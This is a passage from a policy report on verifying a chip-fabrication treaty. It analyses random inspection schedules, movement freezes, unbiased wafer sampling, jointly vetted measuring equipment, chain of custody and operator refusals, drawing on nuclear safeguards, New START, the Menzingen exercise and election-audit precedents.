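The IAEA tried the mailbox method in 1993 at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel factory in South Carolina. For six months, staff made daily declarations about incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies, and inspectors made eight visits to check them. According to a later paper on the field test, the inspectors came unannounced, mostly straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994), a preliminary summary, concluded that key elements of the approach were feasible and practical at a large plant. The trial doesn't show how well the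 method detects cheating, since Westinghouse was a willing host with no known reason to hide anything.

### The holding time a fab already has

A wafer takes about 90 days to make, so a fab has a holding time that no treaty has to impose. It is almost three times as long as the longest holding time in the Brookhaven table.

Suppose the inspectorate holds a lottery every morning with a 6 in 365 chance of a visit that day, which gives an average of six visits a year. The chance of no visit during a particular 90 days is (1 − 6/365)^90, or a little over 22%, so a wafer that is on site for those 90 days has about a 77% chance of being there for at least one visit.

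Inspectors who visit while violating wafers are on site may still fail to sample one. In the running example, each such visit has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 100 violating wafers, which reduces the chance of catching a single 90-day batch to about 76%. An operator that kept 100 violating wafers in production all year would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection.

The 90-day figure assumes that the laboratory can recognise a violating wafer from its first day. If the laboratory needs 30 days' worth of layers to do so, the useful window shrinks to 60 days and the chance of a visit falls to about 63%. A slower process raises the chance, to about 90% at 140 days, the upper industry estimate.

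The operator can also shorten the stay by running the batch as a hot lot. If priority treatment cut a violating batch's stay to 45 days, six visits a year would give only about a 53% chance of a visit in that time. Doubling the visits would restore the chance to about 78%. At an enrichment plant, a cheat who produces faster has to hide more capacity, but a fab can rush a small batch without it looking much different from any other urgent order.

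A treaty could add a holding time for finished wafers, which are also the easiest to analyse. Holding them for 14 extra days would raise the 77% to about 82%. A plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month would then have about 9,200 finished wafers in storage, and its customers would wait two weeks longer for chips.

Fab operators will probably press for exceptions, as nuclear operators have. Boyer and colleagues report that the IAEA has sometimes visited plants outside the normal schedule at the operator's request, so that uranium could leave on time for a fuel factory. In a fab treaty, a visit the operator requests should not replace a random one, because the operator has chosen its date.

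### Random dates and yearly quotas

If a treaty allowed exactly six visits a year and the inspectorate picked six random dates in advance, a given 90-day period within the year would have about an 82% chance of including at least one visit, compared with 77% under the morning lottery. The lottery still has an advantage, because with a fixed number of visits the operator knows after the sixth that nobody will come until January.

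In about 18% of years, at least 90 days would remain after the sixth visit. An operator willing to wait four years would have about a 55% chance of getting such a gap, and could then make a full batch with no risk of a visit. Under the lottery, the chance of a visit is the same every day, however many visits there have been.

New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired in 2026, had this weakness. The American article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, explains that each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. No more than two bases could receive two of the ten. Once two bases had been inspected twice, any other base that had already been inspected once could not be inspected again that year. The rule mattered less for missiles than it would for chips, because nobody can build and remove a missile force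 in a few months without inspections.

A patient operator can also beat a schedule of one visit on a random date in each quarter. Suppose the visit comes on the fifth day of a 90-day quarter. The operator starts its violating batch the next day and finishes on the fifth day of the following quarter. The next visit has about a 6% chance of catching the batch, because it must fall in those first five days.

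Visits every 12 weeks would take only four or five trips a year, but the operator would know the dates and could have decoys ready each time.

The lottery makes budgeting harder. With an average of six visits a year, about one year in sixteen would have two or fewer, and about one in twelve would have ten or more. A treaty could cap the number to protect operators from years with unusually many visits. With a cap of six, inspectors would run out of visits in about 55% of years, which would recreate the free period. With a cap of twelve, this would happen in only about 2% of years.

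The lottery for inspection dates needs the same protection as the draw of wafers. The inspectorate could combine each day's beacon value with a secret it committed to beforehand, then publish the secret at the end of the year so that every party could check the dates. This would prevent the operator from predicting visits and the inspectorate from timing them to disrupt a company just before a product launch. Each fab's wafer draws would need a separate secret, so that publishing one secret does not reveal another.

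Visa applications, flight bookings and hotel reservations can still reveal inspection dates in advance. To hide the dates, the inspectorate could station staff permanently near the fab and tell them about each inspection only that morning, or send teams on trips that usually involve no inspection.

### How much notice treaties give

Existing rules set notice periods according to what the inspected side could do in the time. In the early 1980s, the states with centrifuge technology and the nuclear inspectorates agreed that operators of centrifuge plants must let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. Boyer and colleagues say that this applies during both announced and unannounced inspections. The main purpose is to detect production of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Two hours presumably works because an operator can't rearrange a hall full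 of pipes and centrifuges in that time.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement from 1997, generally gives a state at least 24 hours' notice. When inspectors are already on a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any place there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

New START allowed much longer. According to the American analysis, an inspection went through these stages:

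1. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team would arrive in the country, without naming the site.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the site.
3. Within one hour of that, the host had to impose restrictions on movement there.
4. The host had to bring the team to the site within 24 hours of the naming.
5. Safety briefings and other preliminaries could take up to an hour. After that, nothing large enough to hold an inspectable item could leave until the team had inspected it or let it go.

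The restrictions covered missiles, anything big enough to contain one, and some kinds of work, such as opening silo doors or handling warheads. A fab freeze needs a similar rule about work, because a wafer can change without leaving its machine.

The inspected side had up to an hour to stop movement after hearing the name of the site, and the team might be a day's journey away. That was tolerable for objects the size of a missile, which satellites can often see. The treaty also relied on satellites for new solid-fuel missiles, requiring each side to announce their departure from the factory at least 48 hours ahead so that the other could confirm it. Satellites cannot see wafers being moved inside a building.

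Naming the site late preserves surprise only when there are many possible sites. When an inspection team arrives, a country with dozens of missile bases learns little about which one will be inspected, but a country with one advanced fab knows at once where the team is going.

One New START rule would transfer well to a fab treaty. If fewer than half of the missiles assigned to a base were there when the inspectors named it, they could go elsewhere or go home, and the visit didn't count towards their quota. A fab treaty could let inspectors return without penalty if they found far fewer wafers than the declared production rate implied.

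All of these rules assume that the host continues to admit inspectors. Russia suspended New START inspections in August 2022. Its foreign ministry cited rising COVID-19 infections in the United States and complained that Russian inspectors faced obstacles that American inspectors did not, according to Meduza's *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty* (2022). The ministry called the measure temporary and consistent with the treaty. A state that hosts a fab could find similar reasons, and a 90-day suspension would be long enough to make an entire batch of wafers. Resident inspectors would at least prevent the host from using travel restrictions as an excuse.

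### The order of a visit

The following sequence combines these precedents with the wafer list and the sealed secret. It begins before anyone knows there will be a visit.

1. **Every midnight.** The operator commits to its current wafer list and sends the inspectorate the code. This is the fab's version of the mailbox.
2. **06:00. Notice.** Inspectors present themselves at the gate and hand over the notice. This moment is also the cut-off for the day's wafer list.
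3. **06:05. Movement freeze.** Vehicles stop where they are, machines finish the wafers already inside them, and nobody takes anything out of the building. The inspectorate switches on its own cameras at the exits and along the rails.
4. **06:10. Snapshot.** The operator exports the position of every wafer at 06:00 from its tracking system, along with a log of any moves in the five minutes before the freeze.
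5. **06:20. List commitment**, as described earlier.
6. **06:30. Draw**, from the beacon value and the inspectorate's secret.

The freeze has to come before the snapshot is exported, or the list would be out of date by the time the operator committed to it. The snapshot has to come before the draw, for the reasons given earlier.

The midnight list helps inspectors detect wafers removed between 06:00 and 06:05, or in the hours before if news of the visit leaks. If a guard recognises the inspectors' car at 05:30 and the operator removes its 100 violating wafers, it can delete them from the 06:00 list but not from the one it committed to at midnight. Inspectors can also draw 300 positions from the midnight list and ask where those wafers are now. There is a 95% chance that the draw would include at least one of the missing 100, which the operator would have to produce or account for. Most of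 these checks only require looking at the wafer's mark, so they don't add much laboratory work.

Destroying the wafers would leave the same gap in the records. Because smashing a hundred wafers takes a few minutes, the freeze should include scrap bins. But an operator that destroys violating wafers also loses about 6,000 processors and up to three months of production.

Wafers that were never on any list leave no such hole, so inspectors rely on checking randomly drawn places for them, as described earlier. These checks are much easier when nothing is moving.

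The inspectors must be able to verify the freeze. The chief inspector's order in Iraq had no effect because nobody could enforce it. Boyer and colleagues propose cameras at the points where cylinders connect to an enrichment plant. The IAEA could switch them on remotely when it announces an inspection, to record any attempt to remove undeclared cylinders before the inspectors got in. In a fab, a total stop is easy to check on camera, since every vehicle should be hanging still. A partial stop is much harder, because the inspectors would have to compare each movement with the operator's log.

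The treaty should count any unexplained movement after the notice as a violation, with the same penalty as a violating wafer. Otherwise an operator caught moving a carrier would say that the software had not received the freeze order. Some alarms and accidents will be genuine, so the treaty will need to specify in advance what evidence supports them. Claims that a particular wafer can't be handed over are a separate problem.

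### What a freeze costs

New START barred inspectors from hampering or delaying work at the sites they visited. A missile base can keep working while its gates are closed to large objects, but a fab can't work for long without moving wafers. A lithography machine that processes 150 wafers an hour finishes a 25-wafer lot in ten minutes, then stands idle until the next lot arrives.

If the freeze lasts from 06:00 until inspectors have sealed the last wafer at noon, six visits a year would stop the fab for 36 hours, or 0.4% of the year. A plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month finishes about 27 an hour. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, each freeze would cost about $3.3 million in delayed or lost sales. Six would cost about $20 million, out of annual sales of $4.8 billion.

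The real cost would probably be higher. Queues build up in the wrong places during a freeze, so a fab doesn't return to full speed as soon as the vehicles restart. Some wafers also spoil if they wait too long between steps. A freshly cleaned surface, for instance, may have to go into a furnace within hours, before it oxidises or picks up contamination. Chipmakers are unlikely to publish how much they lose when this happens, but treaty negotiators would need that figure before fixing the length of a freeze.

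A shorter freeze is possible because the inspectorate's secret already stops the operator from replacing only the wafers in the sample. The fab could restart as soon as the operator had committed to the list. Six half-hour stops would total only three hours a year, or 0.03% of the time.

An operator with 100 decoys hidden in the building could use the method that the server smugglers allegedly used. It could wait for the restart and swap all of its violating wafers without knowing the sample, and it would have more than five hours to do so. The full freeze prevents this unless staff can carry the decoys by hand past the cameras. The choice between the two depends on how thoroughly inspectors have searched the building for places to store decoys.

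Inspectors could also shorten the freeze for wafers that would spoil. With each midnight list, the operator could flag the carriers that can't wait. If 20 of the 400 carriers were flagged at 06:00, they would hold 500 wafers, about 15 of which would be in a sample of 300. The inspectors could ask for these 15 first and then release the 20 carriers, while everything else stayed where it was. An operator would gain nothing by flagging its violating carriers every night, since inspectors would reach them before any others.

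## Picking the wafers on site

When inspectors enter the cleanroom, they already have a committed wafer list and a seed, and all movement in the building has stopped. They still have to convert random digits into particular wafers, and a careless conversion favours some wafers over others even when the digits are perfectly random.

### A draw by hand

Suppose one part of a fab holds 137 carriers with 25 slots each, and the inspectors pick wafers with dice (an earlier section covers how trustworthy dice are). They number the carriers 0 to 136 and roll five ten-sided dice, three for the carrier and two for the slot.

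The three carrier dice give a number from 000 to 999. If it is 959 or more, the inspectors throw again. Otherwise they divide it by 137 and keep the remainder. For a throw of 612, the remainder is 612 − 4 × 137 = 64, so they go to carrier 64.

The two slot dice give a number from 00 to 99. The inspectors divide it by 25 and use the remainder as the slot number, with 0 standing for slot 25. A throw of 38 gives slot 13. The inspectors never need to discard a slot throw, because 25 divides 100 exactly.

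Inspectors discard the numbers 959 to 999 so that every carrier is equally likely to be picked. The numbers 000 to 958 include exactly seven for each of the 137 carriers. The other 41 numbers leave remainders of 0 to 40 when divided by 137, so keeping them would give the first 41 carriers eight chances each in 1,000 and the other 96 only seven.

If the operator put 100 violating wafers in the later carriers and inspectors drew 100 wafers, the operator's chance of escaping detection would rise from about 5% to nearly 6%, probably too little to be worth the effort. But the size of the error depends on the number of carriers. With the 400 carriers of the running example, each of the first 200 would come up three times in a thousand and each of the rest twice, and the chance of escape would rise from 5% to about 9%.

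Throwing dice for one wafer at a time doesn't require a secret, since nobody knows the next wafer until the dice stop. But nobody can repeat the draw afterwards.

### Half-empty carriers

Fabs split lots and scrap wafers, so some carriers are partly empty, and the dice will eventually pick an empty slot. Rethrowing only the slot dice, which is the natural response, gives wafers in partly empty carriers a higher chance of being picked, because every carrier is equally likely to be chosen however many wafers it holds. With 137 carriers, a wafer in a full carrier of 25 has a 1 in 3,425 chance on each draw (137 × 25), while a wafer in a carrier holding only 12 has a 1 in 1,644 chance (137 × 12), about twice as high.

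An operator could exploit this by putting only a few compliant wafers in each of many carriers. Suppose 37 of the 137 carriers are full and the other 100 hold five wafers each, for a total of 1,425 wafers. The 100 violating wafers fill four of the full carriers. Inspectors who take 40 wafers and rethrow only the slot dice have about a 69% chance of catching at least one violating wafer. If every wafer were equally likely to be drawn, their chance would be 95%.

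The remedy is to throw all five dice again whenever the chosen slot is empty. Each of the 3,425 combinations of carrier and slot is then equally likely to come up on every throw, and so is every wafer. In this example the inspectors would need about 100 throws to get 40 wafers, compared with about 42 if every carrier were full.

The inspectors also have to see for themselves that a slot is empty. Otherwise, the operator could withhold the wafer in slot 13 by saying the slot is empty.

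### Ranking wafers by hash

A computer can avoid both problems. *Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (Rivest, 2018) describes a method that gives every item a "ticket number". The computer joins the seed to the item's identifier, hashes the result and reads the hash as a number between 0 and 1. The sample is the set of items with the lowest tickets. The selection doesn't depend on which carrier or slot a wafer is in, or on how full the carriers are.

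Suppose five wafers, A to E, get the tickets 0.71, 0.08, 0.55, 0.23 and 0.94. A sample of two consists of B and D, which have the lowest tickets. If the inspectors later want a third wafer, they add C and keep the first two. If they find that D left the fab before the cut-off and should not have been on the list, they remove it, and the sample of two becomes B and C. The order of the other wafers doesn't change.

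Rivest calls a method "consistent" if it has both properties, and both would help in a fab. Inspectors who have taken 300 wafers and want 100 more continue down the ranking, so nobody chooses the extra ones. The treaty should still fix in advance when they may do so. An ordinary random number generator can also extend a sample, but if it picks positions on a list, deleting one early entry shifts everything below it and changes most of the sample. Each correction to the list would then be a new draw, and the operator and the inspectors would argue about every one.

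The sample is also easy to recheck. If the 300th lowest ticket was 0.0297, every wafer with a lower ticket should be in the sample. If the inspectors left out a listed wafer with a ticket of 0.012, anyone could later detect the error or fraud by computing that wafer's hash. Rivest estimates that a typical laptop computes about a million hashes a second, so ranking 92,000 wafers would take about a tenth of a second.

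Ranking by identifier also means an operator gains nothing by padding its list with duplicate entries for innocent wafers, because both entries for a wafer have the same ticket.

The drawback is that the inspectors need every identifier on the list, whereas a draw by position shows them only the entries they ask for. The separate salts described earlier would keep the other fields sealed. If the operator objected to revealing the identifiers, the inspectors could hash the seed with the entry numbers instead. That would work as long as nobody renumbered the list after a correction, but duplicate entries would again have separate tickets.

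### Picking from a stack without counting

Election auditors have tried sampling ballots without lists or computers. In *k-Cut* (Sridhar and Rivest, 2018), the auditor moves some ballots from the top of a stack to the bottom, as in cutting a pack of cards. After a fixed number of cuts, she takes the top ballot.

One cut is not very random, because people avoid very large and very small cuts. Sridhar and Rivest made 1,680 cuts themselves on a stack of 150 numbered ballots from Marion County, Indiana. If every position had been equally likely, each group of ten would have come to the top about 112 times. Positions 40 to 49 came up 200 times, and the last ten only 16 times.

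Repeating the cut removes most of the bias, because the sizes of the cuts add up and wrap around the stack. Sridhar and Rivest computed the effect from their own data:

| Number of cuts | Largest error in the odds of any group of ballots | Excess chance of the most favoured ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 percentage points | 150% |
| 2 | 6.7 percentage points | 21% |
| 3 | 2.2 percentage points | 7% |
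| 6 | 0.07 percentage points | 0.2% |

They recommend six cuts. They calculate that even in an audit of 1,000 ballots, the remaining bias would raise the chance of accepting a wrong election result by less than one percentage point. Auditors can compensate by setting a slightly stricter target at the start.

Six cuts take about 15 seconds. Counting at two and a half ballots a second takes longer than that if the wanted ballot is more than about 37 from the nearer end, as it is 85% of the time in a box of 500. In slides for the MIT Election Lab, Rivest (2018) estimates that cutting is up to about five times faster, and suggests using a random number from a phone to guide each cut, so that a cutter who gets 62 moves roughly 62% of the stack.

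Bare wafers shouldn't be stacked and cut like a deck of cards, because they would scratch. The method could work on stacked trays of finished chips, or on a pack of cards with one card for each carrier. It can't find a specific wafer that was already chosen with a random seed. In his slides, Rivest makes the same point about ballots with identity numbers.

The evidence is also thin. All the measurements come from the two inventors, who were trying to cut fairly and who assume that each cut is independent of the one before. A fab operator's employee might not try to be fair. Sridhar and Rivest require the number of cuts to be fixed in advance, so that a cutter can't stop when a ballot she likes reaches the top. In a pilot audit in Marion County in May 2018, three people each cut the stack once, in turn. This resembles the joint seed, in which one honest contribution is enough. But if the last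 cutter can see the marks and has practised, he has the same advantage as the last party to announce a number. The cards should therefore lie face down.

### Pointing instead of drawing

An inspector could skip these procedures and just point at a wafer. Arms control has long allowed this kind of choice. New START inspectors chose the base and, within agreed limits, what to examine there.

Inspectors who choose wafers freely can use information that a random draw leaves out. Suppose an employee tips off the inspectorate that something is wrong in a certain storage bay. The bay holds 400 wafers in 16 carriers, including the 100 violating wafers. Twelve wafers taken at random from that bay give about a 97% chance of catching at least one violating wafer, slightly higher than with 300 taken from the whole fab.

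Pointing without information is much weaker than drawing at random, because people have habits. Two people who cut stacks of ballots in Indiana showed such habits, though they had no reason to favour any position. If a cheat had put ten violating ballots at the bottom of their stack of 150, 30 draws of one cut each would have had about a 25% chance of finding any of them, compared with 87% for 30 fair draws. If inspectors came several times a year, the operator would learn their habits, such as a preference for carriers at eye level or near the door.

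Member states would also have no way to check an inspector's free choice of wafers. An inspector who picks 300 compliant wafers may be unlucky, lazy or bribed, and the record looks the same in each case. If he picks a competitor's newest design, the operator will accuse him of industrial spying, and he can't prove that he had a legitimate reason without revealing his source. If a random draw picks the same wafer, the inspectorate can show that the selection followed from the seed.

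Inspectors can use both methods, provided that free choices stay few. In the running example, 300 random wafers miss the violation 4.7% of the time. If inspectors replaced 12 of them with wafers of their own choosing, the random part would miss 5.3% of the time. The exchange lowers the overall chance of a miss if the chosen wafers expose the violation in more than about 12% of cases, which seems possible with decent intelligence. If inspectors replaced 100, the chosen wafers would have to expose it about 64% of the time. It would be simpler to add a dozen free choices to the full random sample and accept the extra laboratory work.

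The inspectorate would have to report the two groups separately, since the 95% figure applies only to the random one. A treaty could also limit spying by letting inspectors choose only a bay, from which the seed would pick twelve wafers. This would make it harder to target one customer's product, though a small enough bay might hold only that product.

The operator will learn from any free choice which places the inspectors suspect. If the inspectors go straight to the bay that an employee told them about, the employee may be in danger. They could hide the choice for a few hours by mixing the chosen wafers with the random ones, but once the inspectorate publishes its secret number, anyone can work out which wafers the seed did not select. Inspectors would protect a source better if they sometimes used their free choices on places they did not suspect.

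### What happened at Menzingen

*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a full rehearsal of an inspection, held on 8 March 2023 at a former air-defence base near Menzingen, Switzerland. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, the Swiss army and several partners staged it as if a treaty banned nuclear weapons from such sites. Three groups of six played the inspectors, the hosts and the observers. The base had 32 hardened bunkers, and the inspectors could choose two buildings to enter and up to three items to examine closely.

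If one of the 32 bunkers held a weapon, two random choices would have found it about 6% of the time, so the right to choose only two is of little use without good information. The exercise tested the procedure around the choice, and the hosts' labels caused most of the trouble. It didn't test how inspectors would choose, because the script had named bunkers 212 and 213 beforehand.

The hosts had marked each building on the site plan as either a possible weapons store, which inspectors could choose to enter, or an auxiliary building, which they could not. Walking the site, the inspectors found a bunker that was missing from the plan. The hosts said it belonged to the launch controls and refused to open it. The inspectors measured and photographed its door, which matched the doors of the declared bunkers. They also formally challenged a building marked as auxiliary because it looked like a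 weapons bunker, but again could only measure and photograph it.

Podvig concludes that inspectors should be able to choose any building inside the perimeter, and that the hosts should cover sensitive equipment instead of refusing entry. The same rule would suit a fab. Fabs run many test wafers to check their machines, and if these were exempt from the draw, an operator could hide violating wafers by labeling their carrier "test wafers".

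The hosts had up to two hours to prepare a chosen bunker, while the inspectors watched the entrance to make sure nothing left. In a fab, the equivalent delay is between the request for a wafer and its handover. It should last a minute or two, and inspectors should already be standing at the carrier when they make the request.

Some of the most useful checks were very simple. One inspector partly lifted a pallet and judged that the container on it weighed less than 100 kilograms, too light to hold a nuclear weapon. A host tapped the container, and it sounded hollow. A fab inspector could weigh a wafer carrier before anyone opened it. A wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the scale would show whether the carrier held 24 wafers or 25.

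### Equipment that neither side trusts

Taking away 300 wafers per visit would cost the operator $6 million at the $20,000 per wafer assumed earlier, nearly twice the cost of a six-hour freeze. Removing them would also put customers' designs in a foreign laboratory. An alternative is to examine some wafers on site with a machine that compares the circuit pattern with the declared design and shows only a green or a red light.

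The operator would fear that such a machine secretly stored the designs, and the inspectorate would fear that the operator had rigged it to show green. Both would want to be the last to check it in private, but only one of them can be.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, addresses the same problem for machines that measure warheads. The host presents several identical copies of the machine. The inspecting side randomly picks one for the measurement and at least one more to bring home, where its engineers can take it apart. Inspectors may not open the machine that made the measurement, since it may contain secrets, but if the copies really are identical, examining another one is just as good.

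MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, turned the idea into a sequence:

1. Both sides design the machine together, and each keeps a reference copy.
2. The host checks several copies and satisfies itself that none can leak secrets.
3. The inspecting side randomly picks one copy to use and one or more to take home. The two sides put the rest under joint seal as spares.
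4. The inspecting side takes its copies apart at home and compares them with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen machine in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

This order of steps resolves the dispute over who gets last access. The host has already approved every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspectors pick. The inspectors never see inside the machine they use, but the host couldn't know in advance which copies they would take home.

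Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take two home. If the operator rigs one copy, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it and a 20% chance of taking it home and discovering the rigging. The operator does best by rigging three, which gives a 17.5% chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take no rigged copy home, but also about a 53% chance of getting caught. Taking more copies home makes the operator more likely to be caught, but the operator can always get a 10% chance of success by rigging one of the ten, and only building more copies lowers that chance.

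MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos write that random selection changes the problem of trusting the machine rather than solving it. In slides for the 2012 talk, they call the selection itself "the tip of the iceberg". Inspectors gain time and the use of their own laboratory, but they have to be sure that nobody has altered either copy since the draw. That is hard when one copy is a large machine in a building that the host controls. The researchers suggest building machines from small modules, such as a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, because these are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home. The modules shouldn't be too small, though, because inspectors could lose track of them.

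They add that guarding all the copies can be cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understands the practicalities well. They also assume that both sides want the agreement to work, partly because each will take a turn as host. A fab treaty would lack much of that balance, because only a handful of states have advanced fabs.

A state that makes chips could also plant a flaw in a chip that every copy of the machine uses. Choosing a copy at random would not help, because all of them would be rigged, and the inspectors' engineers would have to find the flaw inside the silicon. Buying plain, older chips from several suppliers and picking among those at random too would be safer.

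Testing the machine on site should be easier in a fab than at a warhead store. MacArthur and colleagues couldn't think of a way to put a known sample of plutonium into the machine without the host knowing which sample it was. Wafers are easier to handle, so inspectors could bring twenty sealed boxes of known wafers, some matching the declared design and some not, and roll dice to set the order in which the machine reads them.

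Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres, with jointly vetted monitoring devices of an open and simple design. The inspected side would scan every device and take a random few apart to check that nobody had added anything. In a fab, both sides would probably want to do this.

### Keeping hold of a drawn wafer

A fair draw is useless if the laboratory receives a different wafer from the one drawn. For each wafer on the sample list, the inspectors could take these steps.

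1. An inspector watches a technician lift the wafer from its slot.
2. The inspector reads the laser mark directly, without relying on the operator's screen, which could show the expected code for any wafer. A magnifying glass may be enough.
3. One person from each side writes down the code, and both sign.
4. They photograph the whole face of the wafer.
5. They put the wafer in a box of its own. Each side adds a seal, and both record the seal numbers.

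Most of these steps have precedents. Wasil and colleagues consider the IAEA's tamper-evident seals on nuclear material the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspections. Under the Menzingen rules, one person from each side had to confirm every length measurement immediately. The hosts took the photographs with their own camera after both sides had agreed on the view, and both sides signed the prints. The inspectors wrote a factual report before leaving, the hosts had an hour to add comments and countersign it, and each side kept a copy. For wafers, the inspectors should at least compare each print with the wafer before they close the box, because the operator owns the camera.

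The rules at Menzingen allowed up to nine inspectors in three groups. If each group checked 100 wafers, it would have three minutes per wafer to finish in the five hours between the first request and noon. That is little time to read, photograph and seal a wafer, so the inspectors may need a larger team or a smaller sample.

The Menzingen exercise didn't include tagging and sealing, because other exercises had covered that step. The organisers assumed that the inspectors had tagged and sealed the items they chose. For convenience, the exercise also used stand-ins in other bunkers for the measurements. One stand-in, an empty container, gave an anomalous reading, so the inspectors reported that they couldn't confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. In a real inspection, this false alarm could have become a diplomatic incident, and the two sides would have needed the original item, still sealed,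 to measure again.

A second measurement is easier to arrange with a wafer because each wafer carries dozens of copies of the same chip. Before the laboratory starts work, both sides could watch its staff cut the wafer into three pieces. The laboratory would analyse one. The operator would keep another, so that it could run its own tests and dispute the result. The third would stay under both sides' seals, and a different laboratory would open it only if the two sides disagreed. The pieces should fit together along their broken edges, which would make it hard to swap one later.

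The laboratory should look at the whole face of the wafer first, since some wafers carry several designs and an operator could hide a few accelerators among phone chips. A neighbouring wafer from the same lot can't replace the third piece, because the operator might have put one violating wafer among 24 compliant ones.

Inspectors could also add some wafers of known content to the shipment, in identical boxes with coded labels. The laboratory wouldn't know which wafers these were, or which fab any wafer came from, so its results on the known wafers would show how often it misses a violation. The sealed pieces would contain trade secrets for as long as they existed, so the treaty should set a date for destroying them with both sides present.

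## When a drawn wafer cannot be reached

So far this report has assumed that the operator hands over every wafer the inspectors request. In a real fab, the operator will sometimes say that a wafer is in a furnace, in quarantine or in a room closed to visitors. Some of these answers will be true. But if the inspectors accept them without checking, the operator can choose which of the drawn wafers get inspected, and the sample can't be trusted even if the draw was perfectly random.

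### Replacing a refused wafer

In the running example, suppose the operator declares 500 of its 10,000 wafers out of reach and puts all 100 violating wafers among them. A draw of 300 will then include about 15 out-of-reach wafers, about three of them violating.

Drawing another wafer for each one refused gives the inspectors no chance of detecting a violation in this example. They still collect 300 wafers, but all of them come from the 9,500 that the operator was willing to hand over, and none of those is violating. Drawing more wafers, even all 9,500, would not change this.

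If the inspectors instead keep the 15 wafers on their list until they receive them, they end up with all 300 wafers that the seed picked, and the chance of detection is 95% again. If they insisted on seeing only five of the 15, chosen at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a violating wafer. That chance would fall to zero if the operator chose the five.

The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the British standard on audit sampling, lets an auditor replace a selected item only if the test doesn't apply to it, as with a cheque that the auditor is satisfied was properly cancelled. If the test applies but the auditor can't carry it out, perhaps because the company has lost the paperwork, she must try another suitable test or, if there is none, count the item as an error. By the same rule, a replacement would be right for a wafer that had demonstrably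 left the fab before the cut-off, but in almost no other case.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the equivalent standard from the US audit regulator, is more lenient. It lets an auditor leave items unexamined if treating them as errors wouldn't change her conclusion. Inspectors could never use this exception, because a single violating wafer changes the conclusion of an inspection, whereas an audit's conclusion can hold despite a few errors. *AS 2315* also requires auditors to consider what the reason for a missing item implies about the risk of fraud and management's integrity.

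### The Cuyahoga County recount

After the 2004 US presidential election, two minor-party candidates asked for a recount in Ohio. State law required each county to count at least 3% of its ballots, chosen at random, both by hand and by machine. If the two counts matched, machines could recount the rest. In Cuyahoga County, repeated mismatches would have meant counting about 600,000 ballots by hand.

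AP's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004* describes the prosecution's allegation that staff worked behind closed doors before the public recount on 16 December and picked ballots they knew would match. Observers at the recount saw long runs of ballots for John Kerry followed by long runs for George W. Bush, which suggested that someone had already sorted them. According to Cleveland Magazine, a supervisor admitted the sorting at a later meeting of the elections board and said staff had done it before recounts for years.

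In January 2007 a jury convicted two employees and acquitted a third. A judge then ordered a new trial, and in November the two pleaded no contest and accepted six months' probation, with no finding of guilt. The defence argued that the board had always worked this way, with its lawyer's knowledge. The special prosecutor said there was no evidence of that, as Turner (2007) reported in *Elections board workers take plea deal*.

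The prosecutor never claimed that the staff had changed the election result. Kerry gained 17 votes in the county's recount and Bush lost six. The alleged motive was to avoid a long and expensive hand count. Fab operators with nothing to hide would have a similar motive to offer the wafers that are easiest to fetch, because hard-to-reach wafers prolong the visit. The Ohio sample was 3% of the ballots, the same share as 300 wafers out of 10,000, but if the prosecutor was right, its size gave no protection.

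### Reasons that physics supports

A wafer inside a running machine is out of reach. Most machines process wafers one or a few at a time and return a 25-wafer lot within about two hours. Batch furnaces heat 100 or more wafers together for several hours, sometimes ten or more including warming up and cooling down. These durations are rough estimates. Opening a furnace halfway through would ruin the whole load and might endanger staff.

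Four furnaces with 125 wafers each would hold 500 wafers, or 5% of those in the running example's fab, so an honest operator might well declare that many out of reach. But inspectors can check that the furnaces are hot and wait for the runs to end. If a ten-hour run started just before the 06:00 notice, the wafers would come out at about 16:00, four hours after the team had planned to finish.

If a machine breaks down with wafers inside, engineers may need a day or more to cool it, clear it of toxic gas and open it. Inspectors can confirm that the machine has stopped, but they can't easily tell whether the failure was genuine.

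The time limits between steps, mentioned earlier as a drawback of the freeze, are also real and range from under an hour to about a day. They don't justify withholding a drawn wafer, because the laboratory will cut it up anyway. They matter only for the other wafers in the carrier, and a technician can remove the drawn one in a minute or two. Inspectors should visit carriers under a time limit first, as the movement freeze procedure already provides.

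### Reasons that are only claims

Other reasons rest on the operator's word or on its own rules. Inspectors have an answer to each.

| What the operator says | What the inspectors can do |
|---|---|
| The wafer is contaminated and on hold | Take it away in a sealed box, which also removes the danger to the fab's machines |
| The customer's contract forbids inspection | Insist, because every wafer carries some customer's design and the exemption would cover the whole fab |
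| The wafer is in a bay closed to visitors | Watch the door while a technician brings the wafer out |
| We scrapped it | Collect the pieces, which still carry the circuit pattern |
| We have just shipped it | Compare the claim with the 06:00 list, and have the wafer brought back if it left before its holding time was over |
| It is in the building next door | Go there |

Inspectors can collect scrapped wafers only if the fab keeps them. At an assumed scrap rate of 2%, a plant that starts 20,000 wafers a month would discard 400 of them. Six months' worth would fill about 100 carriers, a modest amount of storage. Fabs also strip and polish some discarded wafers, destroying the pattern, to reuse them for testing. The treaty would have to forbid this until the storage period ended.

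### Buildings joined by a track

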